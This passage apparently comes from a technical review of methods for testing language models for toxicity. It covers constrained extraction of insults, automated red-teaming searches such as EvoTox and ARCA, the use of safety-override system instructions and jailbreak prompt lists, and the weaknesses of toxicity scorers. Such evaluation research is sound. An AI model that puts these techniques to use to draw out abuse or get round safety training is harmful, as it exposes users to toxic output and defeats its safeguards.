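In the prompted test, insults were easiest to extract when the prompt allowed almost no other ending, as with the first words of a stock abusive phrase. Long prompts that were already abusive or sexual also often worked. Generic openings often failed because many other words could follow them, but some succeeded once the researchers allowed edits and other tokenizations.

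All these percentages come from passages where a human writer had used one of the six insults, so they don't measure how often GPT-2 XL would insult anyone in ordinary use. The 91% figure is the share of passages for which at least one version of the insult was possible under top-40 decoding, however improbable, and is not a toxic fraction.

### The 2.5-fold gain

Kuchnik and colleagues report that the wider search made prompted extraction 2.5 times as successful. This matches the ratio of 91% to 37% (2.46), but the two percentages come from different sets of passages. On the passages both searches covered, the ratio is 91% to 27%, or about 3.4.

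The published figure therefore understates the gain on those passages. But the sample is small. The baseline also succeeded on about 41 of the wider search's roughly 137 successes, and the usual margin of error for such a proportion puts the gain between about 2.7-fold and 4.5-fold. On the full set, the gain can't exceed 2.7-fold, because the baseline already succeeds on 37% of the passages and no search can succeed on more than 100%.

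The smaller set doesn't look like a random sample of the larger one either. A random sample's baseline result would fall within about eight points of the larger set's 37% in 19 cases out of 20, but the smaller set's result was 27%. The unprompted success rate was higher on the smaller set, at 18% compared with 8% on the larger one, and chance would usually account for a difference of only about four points.

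ReLM's search order could explain both differences. If the program processed the most probable prompts first, it would have begun with short, common openings. A model can easily produce those unprompted, but they can end in many ways other than an insult. This is a guess, but it fits the researchers' remark that generic openings often failed. A later test could avoid the problem by drawing 150 passages at random before starting.

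Kuchnik and colleagues call the 2.5-fold gain "data efficiency", meaning more successes per passage of test data, not a faster search. The wider search took about two minutes per prompt. Data efficiency matters when offensive passages are scarce, as they are in many languages other than English. It mattered less here because a text search had found 2,807 passages in seconds. The baseline succeeded on about 1,040 of them, while the wider search had about 137 successes in its five hours. A tester with plenty of English data might learn more from running the baseline on many passages than from running the wider search on a few.

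The prompted result also combines two changes. Separating their effects would require two more runs on the same passages, one with edits but only canonical tokens, and one with every tokenization but no edits. A gain that came mostly from non-canonical tokens would matter mainly to people who run the model themselves.

### The 93-fold gain

In the unprompted test, the wider search extracted 6,616 token sequences from the 2,807 passages, or 2.4 per passage. Kuchnik and colleagues report this as a 93-fold increase over the baseline. The paper's text doesn't state the baseline count, but dividing 6,616 by 93 implies about 71 sequences.

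With canonical tokens and exact spelling, each passage has exactly one token sequence, so 71 extractions must come from 71 passages, or 2.5% of the total. The wider search succeeded on 8% of passages, which is about 225. (The 8% can't be the baseline's own rate, because 225 baseline extractions and a 93-fold gain would make nearly 21,000.) By the number of passages, the gain is therefore about 3.2-fold:

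| | Baseline | Wider search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages with at least one extraction | 71 | 225 | 3.2 |
| Token sequences per successful passage | 1 | 29 | 29 |
| Token sequences in total | 71 | 6,616 | 93 |

That is close to the gain in the prompted test, which was about 3.4-fold on the smaller set of passages and at most 2.7-fold on the full set. Most of the remaining factor of 29 comes from counting slightly different versions of the same passage. Kuchnik and colleagues attribute most of the extractions to edits in the longer passages, which have more places for an edit. With 95 characters to choose from, a 60-character passage has about 11,400 versions that are one edit away. The count can also include the same text more than once if the model can produce it with different token sequences.

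Two passages contributed more than 900 extractions each, close to the limit of 1,000 per passage, and together they account for at least 27% of the total. With a limit of 100, they would have added 200 extractions instead of more than 1,800, and the gain would have been smaller for the same model. A higher limit, or allowing two edits, could have produced a gain far larger than 93-fold.

The researchers conclude that exact-match tests may severely underestimate people's exposure to toxic text. The 3.2-fold gain gives this some support, because exact matching missed about two thirds of the passages from which the wider search could extract something. The 93-fold gain adds little support, because thousands of extractable versions can have a negligible total probability.

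Adding up the probabilities of the versions would measure exposure better than counting them. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* does this for memorised training text. In one of its examples, a model from Meta's first LLaMA series reproduces a passage of *The Great Gatsby* exactly with a probability of 14.3%. Two near matches have probabilities of 14.8% and 6.7%, so the chance of seeing some version of the passage is at least 35.8%. Including the near matches triples the number of versions but raises the probability by a factor of 2.5. The two measures would differ much more if there were thousands of very improbable versions.

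The method keeps the 20 most probable unfinished continuations at each step and discards the others. At the end, it adds the probabilities of those that are close enough to the target. The sum is a lower limit on the probability of extraction, since some discarded continuations may have led to near matches. The method takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples, whereas a reliable estimate from sampling alone can take around 100,000 samples. OLMo 2 32B, a large open model, had an extraction probability of at least one in 1,000 for 1.42% of Wikipedia passages when only exact copies counted, and for 2.57% when near matches counted too.

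This search would need changes before it could test for insults. It relies on a memorised passage usually being among a model's most probable continuations, but an insult may rank far below the top 20 and drop out immediately. ReLM avoids this problem by following only paths that fit the pattern. A tester could use a pattern to choose the paths and then add up their probabilities, counting each token sequence once. The tester would also have to measure edits in characters, as ReLM does. The study of memorised text measures them in whole tokens, but replacing one token can turn an insult into a compliment.

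### When an edit changes the test

Single-character edits can also change an insult's meaning. Kuchnik and colleagues mention an edit that turned an insult into "witch", which the search still counted as a success. They describe such false positives as occasional but give no rate. Many other edits left the insult recognisable, for example by adding a punctuation mark beside it, replacing a letter with a symbol or spelling the word as it sounds.

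A tester can remove some of the false positives by subtracting a dictionary of harmless words from the pattern, which is a standard operation on such graphs. This won't catch every case, because "witch" is itself an insult in some sentences. A person should still read a random sample of the matches. The tester should draw the sample by passage, because otherwise a few passages with hundreds of versions each would dominate it.

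Another problem is that the reported success rates combine edits to the prompt with edits to the insult. In their talk, Kuchnik and colleagues illustrate the wider search with the sentence "He's an idiot". One variant changes "an" to "a" in the prompt, so the model is responding to different input. Another replaces the first letter of "idiot" with the digit 1, so the model has produced different output.

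Some of the edited prompts contained the first character of the insult, so the model only had to complete the word, which is easier than producing the whole insult. A tester measuring the effect of typing errors should exclude these prompts. Reporting edits to the prompt separately from edits to the output would also help developers, who might address the first with better training and the second with a better output filter.

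Some increase is inevitable because a passage counts as a success if any of its thousands of versions works. To measure how much, the tester could run a control, replacing each insult with a harmless word that is about as long and as common but doesn't fit the passage, then repeating the same two searches. If the wider search also made these words three times as easy to extract, the gain would reflect the number of attempts more than toxicity.

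### When extra tokenizations weaken an effect

Widening the search in the insult test could only add successes, but Kuchnik and colleagues found that a similar change weakened a measured effect in a test of gender bias. They used the pattern "The (man|woman) was trained in" followed by one of ten fields, such as art, medicine or computer science, and collected 5,000 samples for each gender from GPT-2 XL.

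Since they wanted to estimate how often each field appeared, they sampled at random instead of listing the likeliest matches. Random sampling from a graph needs some care. Suppose that a pattern covers four strings: a, b, bb and bbb. Choosing evenly between the arrows for "a" and "b" would produce "a" half the time, although it is only one string in four. To sample evenly from a set of prompts, ReLM gives each arrow a probability in proportion to the number of complete strings that lie beyond it:

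p(arrow) = strings beyond this arrow / strings beyond all arrows from the same point

Here "b" would get three quarters. Without this correction, 80% of the edits to the prompt fell in its first six characters, when they should have been spread evenly over about 20.

The researchers then used a chi-squared test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one they observed:

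| Tokens | Prompt supplied | Edits | Probability under chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | Yes | None | 10⁻²²⁹ |
| Canonical | Yes | One | 10⁻⁵⁴ |
| All | No | None | 10⁻¹⁸ |

All three results are overwhelming evidence that the model associates men and women with different fields, but the difference was clearest with canonical tokens and exact spelling. There, the model associated women more with medicine, social sciences and art, and men more with computer science, information systems and engineering. When the researchers allowed edits, the difference reversed for art and business. When they allowed every tokenization and supplied no prompt, most samples ended in "art" for both genders.

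The way "trained" was split into tokens seems to be responsible. The sampling procedure chose one non-canonical split ten times as often as the canonical one, and after that split the model tended to produce words that begin with "art", such as "artificial". The lack of a prompt can't be the whole explanation, because the results were also much flatter when the researchers supplied a prompt and allowed every tokenization.

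*Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (2024) describes how a pattern can push a model into an unusual sequence of tokens. Suppose a program forces a model to write "racecar" by blocking every token that doesn't fit. Because the model has no information about the restriction, it may begin with "r", which is a more probable opening than the whole word. It may then have to finish with odd pieces such as "a", "ce" and "car". Its predictions after those pieces can be very different from those after the usual tokens for "racecar".

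The same distortion could affect a toxicity test that samples from a restricted model. If a pattern pushes the model toward unusual tokens, the share of insults in its outputs may rise or fall for reasons unrelated to its normal behaviour. ReLM's search for the most likely matches is less vulnerable because it ranks each path by the probability the model assigns to it. Testers who sample should report results for canonical and non-canonical tokens separately, since an average can hide a strong effect in one of them.

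### Replications and later systems

Kuchnik and colleagues ran two more experiments, one on memorised web addresses and one on a reading test. Adamson and Song (2025) repeated both in *Replicating ReLM Results*, along with the gender-bias test, but they did not repeat the insult test.

The experiment with web addresses shows how much the likeliest-first search helps. ReLM searched GPT-2 XL for addresses that led to real pages and found them 15 times as fast as the best random-sampling baseline. More than 90% of short random samples were duplicates. Samples of up to 64 tokens led to a real page nearly as often as ReLM's matches did, but each attempt took 48 times as long. Adamson and Song measured a roughly tenfold speedup with a tenth as many attempts and different hardware.

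In the reading test, GPT-2 models had to supply the last word of a passage. Kuchnik and colleagues first required the answer to be a word from the passage, then also required it to end the text, and finally excluded common words such as "it". These restrictions raised the smallest GPT-2's accuracy from 27% to 52%. In Adamson and Song's replication, which used 100 passages instead of about 500, accuracy rose from 35% to 48%. This improvement is about half as large, although with so few passages some of the difference could be chance. In the gender-bias test, they again found that the model linked women with medicine and men with computer science.

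The replication therefore supports ReLM's general method and the direction of its results, though two of the gains were smaller. It provides no direct evidence about the 2.5-fold and 93-fold figures.

Much of the later work on token graphs instead aims to force a model's output into a required format. *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (2026), for example, adapts the conversion from characters to tokens for diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage repeatedly rather than writing one token at a time.

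The closest successor for toxicity is *BEAVER*, by Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025). Their program also explores a model's outputs from the most probable downwards, but it adds up probabilities instead of listing matches. It sorts complete outputs into acceptable and unacceptable, and keeps track of the probability it hasn't yet explored. Suppose the acceptable outputs so far add up to 55%, the toxic ones to 15% and the unexplored remainder to 30%. The chance of a toxic output must then lie between 15% and 45%. If the tester's limit is 10%, the search can stop, because even the minimum of 15% is above the limit.

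BEAVER accepts any automatic scorer that always gives the same text the same label. For toxicity, the researchers used Detoxify and marked an output of up to 32 tokens as toxic if it or any opening part of it scored at least 0.5. Detoxify covers far more than six insults, but the guarantee depends on its labels. BEAVER uses the model's full probabilities at a temperature of 1, so its results don't apply directly to a product that uses top-40 decoding.

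The researchers tested five instruction-tuned open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama series, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They used 300 prompts that combined toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts with system instructions designed to override safety training. Under these conditions, the program could show for three of the models that the chance of a toxic output was above 10% on most prompts. For the other two, both from the Qwen3 series, it could show this on only 18% and 31% of prompts, but it could not determine whether the chance was above 10% on another 35% and 44%.

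BEAVER proved that the 10% limit was exceeded for 7.6 times as many prompts as a method based on random sampling did. The comparison favors BEAVER because the sampling method had to meet the same standard of certainty. It could count only the exact probability of each distinct output it drew. A 32-token output usually has a tiny probability, so even many toxic samples might establish only a small total probability of toxic output.

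Ordinary statistical sampling would settle many of these cases quickly. If a prompt's true toxic rate were 10%, eight or more of 20 outputs would be toxic only about four times in 10,000. A prompt that leads to toxic text two times in three would nearly always produce at least eight. Twenty outputs of 32 tokens take at most 640 runs of the model, while BEAVER averaged between about 450 and 600 for four of the five models. BEAVER's advantage is that its limits are certain. They hold for every output the model could write within the maximum length, and a second run gives the same answer.

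No published study seems to have repeated the insult test on a current model. GPT-2 XL is a base model from 2019, so its 91% can't be assumed to hold for an instruction-tuned model of 2026. Companies could run such a test on their own models, but outside researchers could run it only on models with public weights, because the search needs token probabilities at every step and most commercial services don't provide them in full.

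A repeat would also need a different criterion for success, such as a minimum probability. Safety training might lower the chance of an insult from 1% to one in a billion by making the model almost always begin with a refusal. If the insult still ranked 30th, ReLM would count it as extractable both before and after training, while a minimum probability would reveal the improvement.

The pattern would also need more context. An instruction-tuned model may repeat a user's insult when refusing to insult someone, as in "I won't call your brother an idiot", and a search for the word alone would count that sentence as a success.

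## Searching automatically for prompts that draw out toxicity

Fixed prompt sets find little toxicity in a well-trained model. The models in *TriEval* refused every direct request for abuse, and a tester who sent them another thousand such requests might learn nothing new. An automatic search scores each reply and then tries variations of whichever prompt has worked best so far.

### The search loop

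Most of these programs follow roughly the same steps:

1. Start from a seed, which is usually a question from an existing prompt set.
2. Rewrite it in several ways, usually with a second language model.
3. Send each rewrite to the model under test.
4. Score the replies with an automatic scorer.
5. Keep the prompt with the highest-scoring reply as the parent for the next round.
6. Stop when the budget, such as a fixed number of queries, runs out.

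Here are three rounds of an invented search with five rewrites each:

| Round | Parent's score | Scores of the rewrites | Score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.05, 0.12, 0.03, 0.21, 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.10, 0.18, 0.07, 0.15, 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.16, 0.34, 0.11, 0.22, 0.06 | 0.34 |

Ten of the 15 rewrites score lower than their parent, but the score of the prompt kept never falls. Real searches also depend on rare improvements. *ToxSearch* uses 12 kinds of rewriting, and each lowered the toxicity score on average, by 0.06 to 0.18.

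Luck affects which prompts survive, because a model can answer the same prompt in different ways and ToxSearch collects only one reply per prompt. A prompt that usually leads to a harmless answer can survive a round because of one unusually toxic reply.

### EvoTox

*How Toxic Can You Get?* (Corbo, Bancale and colleagues, 2025) describes EvoTox, a search program that needs a model's replies but not its weights. In each round, it chooses between a parent prompt and five rewrites of it by a second language model, each aimed at a different category of offensive content, such as insults or racism. A session starts from one of about 1,900 questions in a published set and lasts ten rounds, or 50 tests.

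EvoTox rates each reply by the highest of six Perspective API scores, including those for insults, threats and profanity. Its results aren't directly comparable with ordinary toxicity scores, because the highest of six scores is usually higher than any particular one.

The paper lists five models with 7 to 671 billion parameters as subjects but tests only four: Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Vicuna 13B and DeepSeek-V3. The fifth, a version of Vicuna without safety training, only rewrites prompts. The researchers paired each tested model with itself as the rewriter and with one or both versions of Vicuna, for a total of 11 pairings.

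They compared EvoTox with five baselines. One picked questions at random from the seed set, and two used published collections of harmful requests. The other two used prompts designed to get round safety training, either from a published list or from a program called AutoDAN. The researchers repeated the sessions 100 times and measured effect size as the chance that a random EvoTox session reaches a higher score than a random baseline session, with ties counting as half:

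effect size = P(EvoTox higher) + ½ × P(tie)

A value of 0.5 means no difference. EvoTox scored above 0.9 against every baseline in every pairing, and up to 1.0 against random choice.

These values show that EvoTox reliably scores higher, but not by how much. If every EvoTox session peaked at 0.31 and every random session at 0.30, the effect size would be 1. In preliminary runs, the average score levelled off at about 0.35, which is below the usual cut-off of 0.5 for calling a text toxic.

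The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of steering prompts towards offensive subjects from the effect of using scores to decide which prompts to keep, since EvoTox does both. A control that made 50 rewrites of the seed without selecting among them would show how much the search contributes.

### Versions, models and running time

The basic version of EvoTox gives the rewriter a few examples of rephrasing but no results from the current session. A second version adds the parent's score. A third also halves any score above 0.35, to push a stalled search towards new wording. Under this rule, a reply that scores 0.6 counts as 0.3 and ranks below one that scores 0.34, although the program still records the higher-scoring reply. The fourth version also shows the rewriter the last five steps of the search.

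The first three versions rarely differed significantly. Corbo and colleagues report that the basic version reached the highest peak in 9% of cases, the second in 36% and the third in 54%. These percentages match one, four and six of the 11 pairings, and 11 pairings are too few to rank the versions.

The fourth version usually did worse. The table shows the chance that a session with the basic version beats one with the fourth, together with EvoTox's average time overhead:

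| Tested model | Rewriter: the same model | Rewriter: Vicuna | Rewriter: Vicuna without safety training | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 27% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.90 | Same model | 0.91 | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.88 | Not measured |

The researchers suggest that the longer instructions overwhelm the rewriter. The DeepSeek-V3 row fits this explanation, since the history did not worsen the results when that much larger model did the rewriting.

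The time overhead is modest because the tested model's replies usually take longest, at around ten seconds each, while scoring takes about a tenth of a second. With a 35% overhead, a baseline could run about 67 tests in the time EvoTox takes to run 50. The 27% overhead for Llama 3 is puzzling because the paper also reports that rewriting took about as long as replying for that model, which would suggest an overhead closer to 100%.

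### What people thought of the results

Eighty-one people compared the fluency of EvoTox's prompts with that of other prompts, on a scale from −1 (EvoTox's is much less fluent) to 1 (much more fluent). EvoTox averaged 0.50 against the published list of prompts for getting around safety training, 0.13 against AutoDAN and −0.14 against the original questions. Only the first difference is large, and the raters agreed only slightly on the other two. Still, EvoTox's prompts seem to read almost as naturally as the questions they came from.

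Thirty psychologists and psychotherapists then rated replies from 1 (not toxic) to 5 (extremely toxic). Replies to seed questions averaged 1.6, and replies to prompts from the last round averaged 4.5. This is good evidence that EvoTox found text people consider offensive, not just errors in Perspective API. If Perspective API scored the rated replies near the average of 0.35, it was probably underrating them.

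The gap is partly due to selection, because the last-round reply was selected from dozens and the seed's reply was not. The raters also saw no replies from the other baselines, so their judgments don't show that people would find the replies EvoTox draws out more toxic than those from the other methods. All 30 raters were Western European, and people from elsewhere might judge toxicity differently.

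### Earlier approaches

Before EvoTox, researchers had already used language models to write test prompts. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues had DeepMind's Gopher model write half a million questions for a chatbot built on the same model. A classifier marked about 18,000 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the question writer for questions that led to offensive replies, and the share of offensive replies rose to more than 40%.

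EvoTox uses the scores to choose among prompts, whereas this method uses them to train the model that writes the prompts. In both cases, the questions can be inoffensive. The classifier marked 2.3% of the first half-million questions as offensive and at most 19% of those written after reinforcement learning, compared with 36% of questions that paid testers wrote for an earlier dataset. Automatic and human testers may therefore find different failures.

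Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, worked directly with a model's probabilities. Their program, ARCA, can look for a prompt after which greedy decoding produces a chosen string. It can also search for the prompt x and the output o together, by maximising:

φ(x, o) + λ × log p(o | x)

Here φ scores how well the pair fits the tester's description, such as a harmless prompt with a toxic output. The second term favours outputs that the model is likely to write after that prompt, and λ sets its weight. ARCA changes one token at a time. It ranks the whole vocabulary with a quick estimate, then calculates the exact value for the best few candidates.

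The researchers tested ARCA on GPT-2 Large and on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. One task was to find prompts that would make the model produce specific toxic comments three tokens long. On GPT-2, ARCA succeeded for 58% of the comments that at least one method could elicit, compared with 29% and 4% for two older methods. Many of the prompts were gibberish, so they were little guide to what users would see. Adding a term for fluency produced more natural prompts. ARCA also needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it to test most commercial models.

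### What the highest score supports

The highest toxicity score a search finds is only a lower limit on the worst case, so a search that finds nothing toxic doesn't rule out a prompt that would draw out toxic text. According to Jones and colleagues, proving that no such failure exists is an unsolved problem. BEAVER's later guarantees don't solve it, since each covers a single prompt.

How much a clean search, one that finds no toxic replies, should reassure a developer depends on how often the search finds them in other models, both unsafe and acceptable. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a way to calculate this. Suppose a search finds a toxic reply in 90% of runs on unsafe models and 10% of runs on acceptable ones. Clean runs then occur 10% of the time with unsafe models and 90% of the time with acceptable ones, so a clean run divides the odds that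 a model is unsafe by nine. If the search instead finds a toxic reply in 85% of runs on acceptable models, a clean run lowers those odds by only a third.

Testers can estimate the first percentage by running the search on a model they already know to be unsafe. They should count each complete run as one trial because, as Kaur points out, prompts that are each chosen in response to the last are not independent tests.

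A search also does not measure how often users will see toxic text. In the experiment by Perez and colleagues, changing only the questions raised the chatbot's share of offensive replies more than tenfold.

Even the winning prompt's score can be too high, because the search selected the prompt partly for a reply that happened to score high. *ToxSearch* took 437 high-scoring prompts from searches on Llama 3.1 8B and tried each once on six other models. The average score fell from 0.34 to between 0.16 and 0.24. The paper attributes the drop to differences between the models, but the 0.34 is an average of the scores that got the prompts selected, while the other models' averages come from one new reply per prompt. New replies from Llama 3.1 would probably have averaged below 0.34 too. Retesting the prompts on Llama 3.1 would show how much of the drop comes from differences between the models.

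### Exploiting the scorer

A search for high toxicity scores can find the scorer's mistakes as easily as it finds toxic text. When Jones and colleagues used a neural toxicity classifier as their target, ARCA found non-toxic text that the classifier rated as toxic. They replaced the classifier with a cruder score that adds up a separate toxicity value for each token. This score was harder to exploit, but it misses insults made of individually harmless words.

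Even a fairly accurate scorer is likely to raise false alarms over many tests. If it wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as toxic, a run of 50 independent harmless replies has a 39% chance of including at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). In a run of 2,000, a false alarm is almost certain. A search makes this worse, because it treats the false alarm as a success and produces more prompts like the one that triggered it.

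The main sign that a search is exploiting its scorer's errors is a score that keeps rising while ratings from a second scorer, or from a person reading the replies, stay the same. Testers should therefore guide the search with one scorer, confirm the results with another, and have people read the highest-scoring replies. For EvoTox, ratings from psychologists and psychotherapists provided this human check.

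### Collapsing onto one theme

A search can also find one weakness and keep returning to it. Reinforcement learning pushed the rate of offensive replies above 40%, but 78% of the questions then contained the same word. Fixing that pattern might remove most of the recorded failures and leave other weaknesses untouched. Early versions of ToxSearch, which kept a fixed number of prompts, quickly settled on one topic and found no toxic replies.

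Two programs from 2026 try to prevent this. *ToxiPrompt* (Lee and Lee, 2026) aims to balance the diversity of prompts against the toxicity of replies. *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) extends ToxSearch by sorting prompts into groups and improving several groups in parallel. Over five runs on Llama 3.1 8B, the highest toxicity score was 0.73 with grouping and 0.47 without, and the prompts covered more topics with grouping. The 95th percentile was almost the same (0.30 and 0.31), so grouping mainly affected the most extreme results. The evidence is limited, partly because the paper elsewhere gives the highest score as 1.0.

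A high score alone can't rule out a collapse, as a follow-up from November 2026 shows. In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) compared four ways of forming groups. They scored illicit content instead of toxicity, but the same problem can arise with either. Two methods tied for first, with a median score of 0.80 for each run's 50 best prompts. With one, the 21 groups whose best score was above 0.9 covered 20 topics. With the other, 70 ungrouped prompts scored above 0.9 but covered only seven topics, and 34 of them descended from a single seed.

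The best prompts became less varied under every method as scores rose. Testers can detect a collapse in variety by counting how many seeds and topics the top prompts come from and checking whether one word or phrase dominates.

### Matching the budgets

The highest score tends to rise with the number of attempts, so methods should be compared using the same number. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a study in which one method for drawing out harmful replies succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. The first method had 392 replies per request and succeeded if at least one counted as harmful, while the second had only one reply. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts, so the gap is little evidence of which method is better.

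As a simple baseline, they recommend sending the original request as many times as the search sends its rewrites. In their test, this did nearly as well as the best of the more elaborate methods from another study. EvoTox's comparison gave every method 50 tests but didn't include this baseline.

Two searches that run for the same number of rounds can make different numbers of queries. ToxSearch rewrites each parent in ten ways and combines each pair of parents in two ways, so a round produces up to 22 new prompts with two parents (2 × 10 + 1 × 2) and up to 36 with three (3 × 10 + 3 × 2). Over 50 rounds, the maximum is between 1,100 and 1,800 queries. Shelar and Desell gave ToxSearch and the version that uses groups the same number of rounds, so one may have had more attempts than the other. The follow-up limited each run to 2,000 different prompts, which makes for a fairer comparison.

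To compare two models, a tester should run a separate search on each, with the same seeds, rewriter, scorer, number of queries and number of replies per prompt. Reusing prompts that a search found on one model makes that model look worse. Letting each model rewrite its own prompts is also unfair, because the rewriter affects the result. In the EvoTox experiments, using the version of Vicuna without safety training as the rewriter led to higher scores than letting models rewrite prompts for themselves. Chouldechova and colleagues note that a scorer may also make more mistakes on one model's replies than on another's, which can make equally safe models score differently.

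Finally, the tester needs enough complete runs. In the follow-up, Shelar and Desell ran each method ten times, and each run took 18 to 22 hours for the four methods that used groups. The largest difference they tested between grouping methods was 0.156, with a 95% interval from −0.004 to 0.315. Even with that many queries, they couldn't tell which method was better, and comparing two models from a single search on each would be much less reliable.

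## Scoring the outputs

Testers need a scorer to label each output as toxic or harmless, and the choice of scorer can change the result as much as the choice of prompts. *Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) ran eight automatic scorers on the same texts. Perspective API labelled 55.7% of them toxic, and the other seven labelled from 6.0% to 87.8%. Two of those seven were the same kind of neural network, built the same way but trained on different collections of labelled posts, and one labelled 37.5% of the texts toxic while the other labelled 6.0%.

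The researchers measured how well each scorer agreed with Perspective API using Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The closest scorer had a kappa of 0.66. Given how often each of the two labeled texts toxic, this means they agreed on about 83% of the texts, compared with 49% expected by chance. The other six had kappas between 0.01 and 0.47. Part of the spread comes from differing definitions, since several of these scorers detect hate speech, which is narrower than toxicity.

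### What each kind of scorer gets wrong

| Scorer | Often misses | Often flags wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | Sarcasm, stereotypes, respelled insults | Friendly swearing, quotations, harmless senses of a word |
| Trained classifier | Implicit toxicity, disguised spelling | Profanity without hostility, dialect, names of minority groups |
| Language-model judge | Anything its instructions leave out | Ordinary posts, in models that catch the most hate speech |
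| Human rater | Coded language, harm to groups the rater doesn't belong to | Reclaimed slurs and in-jokes |

Gehman and colleagues inadvertently showed how little toxic text a word list catches. They blocked GPT-2 from writing the words on a published list of profanity and slurs, then scored its outputs with Perspective API. The toxicity probability after non-toxic openings fell only from 0.48 to 0.43. Scoring the same outputs with the word list would have found almost nothing. The one great advantage of word lists is that anyone can rerun them in ten years and get the same answer. They suit tests of explicit toxicity, such as extraction.

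Trained classifiers learn from thousands or millions of labelled examples, but they still depend heavily on individual words. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) labelled 7,838 texts from six language models by hand as hateful or not, then ran eight detectors on them. Perspective API correctly passed 81.5% of the non-hateful texts from GPT-3.5 but only 46.3% of those from GPT-4. It therefore wrongly flagged about 390 of GPT-4's 726 non-hateful texts. Only 321 of GPT-4's texts were hateful, so most of the flags on its texts must have been false. GPT-4 swore more for emphasis, and 53% of its non-hateful texts contained profanity, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5.

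Classifiers also detect implicit toxicity poorly. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, tested several models on covert toxicity such as veiled insults. Even after extra training on covert examples, the best models reached an AUC of only 0.607. AUC is the chance that a random toxic text scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that five commercial moderation services also missed implicit hate, and that they over-flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that oppose hate speech.

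A language-model judge is a general model that follows written instructions to label each text. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) tested three fairly small judges, from Meta, Mistral AI and Google, on three datasets of hateful and harmless posts, varying the definition of hate speech in the instructions. A more detailed definition sometimes helped the judges catch more hate speech and sometimes mainly reduced false alarms. More detail helped with implicit hate in particular, but the effect differed between models and datasets. A tester should therefore check a judge and its instructions together, on the kind of text the judge will label.

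Some judges apply a fixed safety policy, and a test can understate their accuracy if its labels don't match that policy. In *Advancing Content Moderation* (2024), Meta's Llama Guard 3 labelled 20% of hateful tweets and 69% of merely offensive ones as normal. The paper interprets this as an inability to detect offensive language, but ordinary rudeness may not break Llama Guard's policy. OpenAI's moderation model missed fewer tweets of both kinds. In general, though, the models that caught the most hate speech were less accurate on normal tweets.

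Human ratings are the usual standard for judging the other three methods, but they are more reliable for some texts than others. In the HateBench labels, agreement between raters was 0.96 for GPT-4's texts and 0.61 for those from OPT, an older Meta model, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. OPT's texts were longer and may have been less coherent. Human ratings can therefore be least reliable for the weakest model in a comparison.

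Human ratings can also show how often people notice an improvement that was measured automatically. Suau and colleagues developed a way to make models less toxic, and their classifier recorded a fall in Mistral 7B's toxicity probability from 0.38 to 0.17. They then showed people pairs of outputs from the original and modified models. Raters found the modified model's output less toxic in 37% of the pairs, more toxic in 12%, and no different in 51%.

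### How Perspective API became the standard

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched Perspective API in 2017, after working with the foundation behind Wikipedia on personal attacks in its discussions. News sites used it to moderate comments, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. It was free and quick, and it eventually covered 18 languages. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study it:

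| Use of Perspective API | Papers |
|---|---|
| As a detector to compare with others | 83 |
| To evaluate language models | 61 |
| To measure toxicity in online discussions | 50 |
| To filter training data | 29 |
| As the subject of a critique | 18 |

The review argues that researchers adopted Perspective API more because others had than because anyone had validated it for their purposes. It traces much of the trouble to how toxicity is defined. Under the API's public definition, a comment is toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion, but the instructions for the people who labelled the training data required only one or the other. The second criterion is also doubtful. In one experiment cited in the review, removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds made them spend less time there, so such posts seem to hold some readers'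 attention.

Papers have often stretched the tool to cover other concepts. When researchers compared its scores with human labels for incivility in tweets from members of the US Congress, the best F1 score at any cut-off was 0.33. (F1 combines the share of real cases a scorer finds with the share of its flags that are right, and 1 is perfect.)

The scores themselves are easy to misread. Gehman and colleagues treated a score as the probability that a text is toxic, because Jigsaw had calibrated the scores. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw did so on data that was half toxic and half harmless. Real outputs are rarely like that. If s is the score and r is the real share of toxic texts, the probability becomes:

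p = s × r / (s × r + (1 − s) × (1 − r))

If 2% of the new texts are toxic (r = 2%), a text that scores 0.9 has about a 16% probability of being toxic, and one that scores 0.5, the usual cut-off, has a 2% probability. This assumes that the scores were accurate on the balanced data and that the new texts differ from that data only in the proportion that are toxic.

Perspective API scores a text in isolation, so it can miss a continuation that is offensive only because of its prompt. The review also cites evidence that the API scores only the first 501 characters, roughly 125 tokens of English, so the score may not reflect abuse at the end of a 200-token output.

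### Silent retraining and the rescoring study

Jigsaw retrained Perspective API from time to time, often without announcing it, and users couldn't request an older version. Some retraining was necessary because slurs and coded language change. But it meant that two papers using Perspective API could have scored their outputs with different versions of it.

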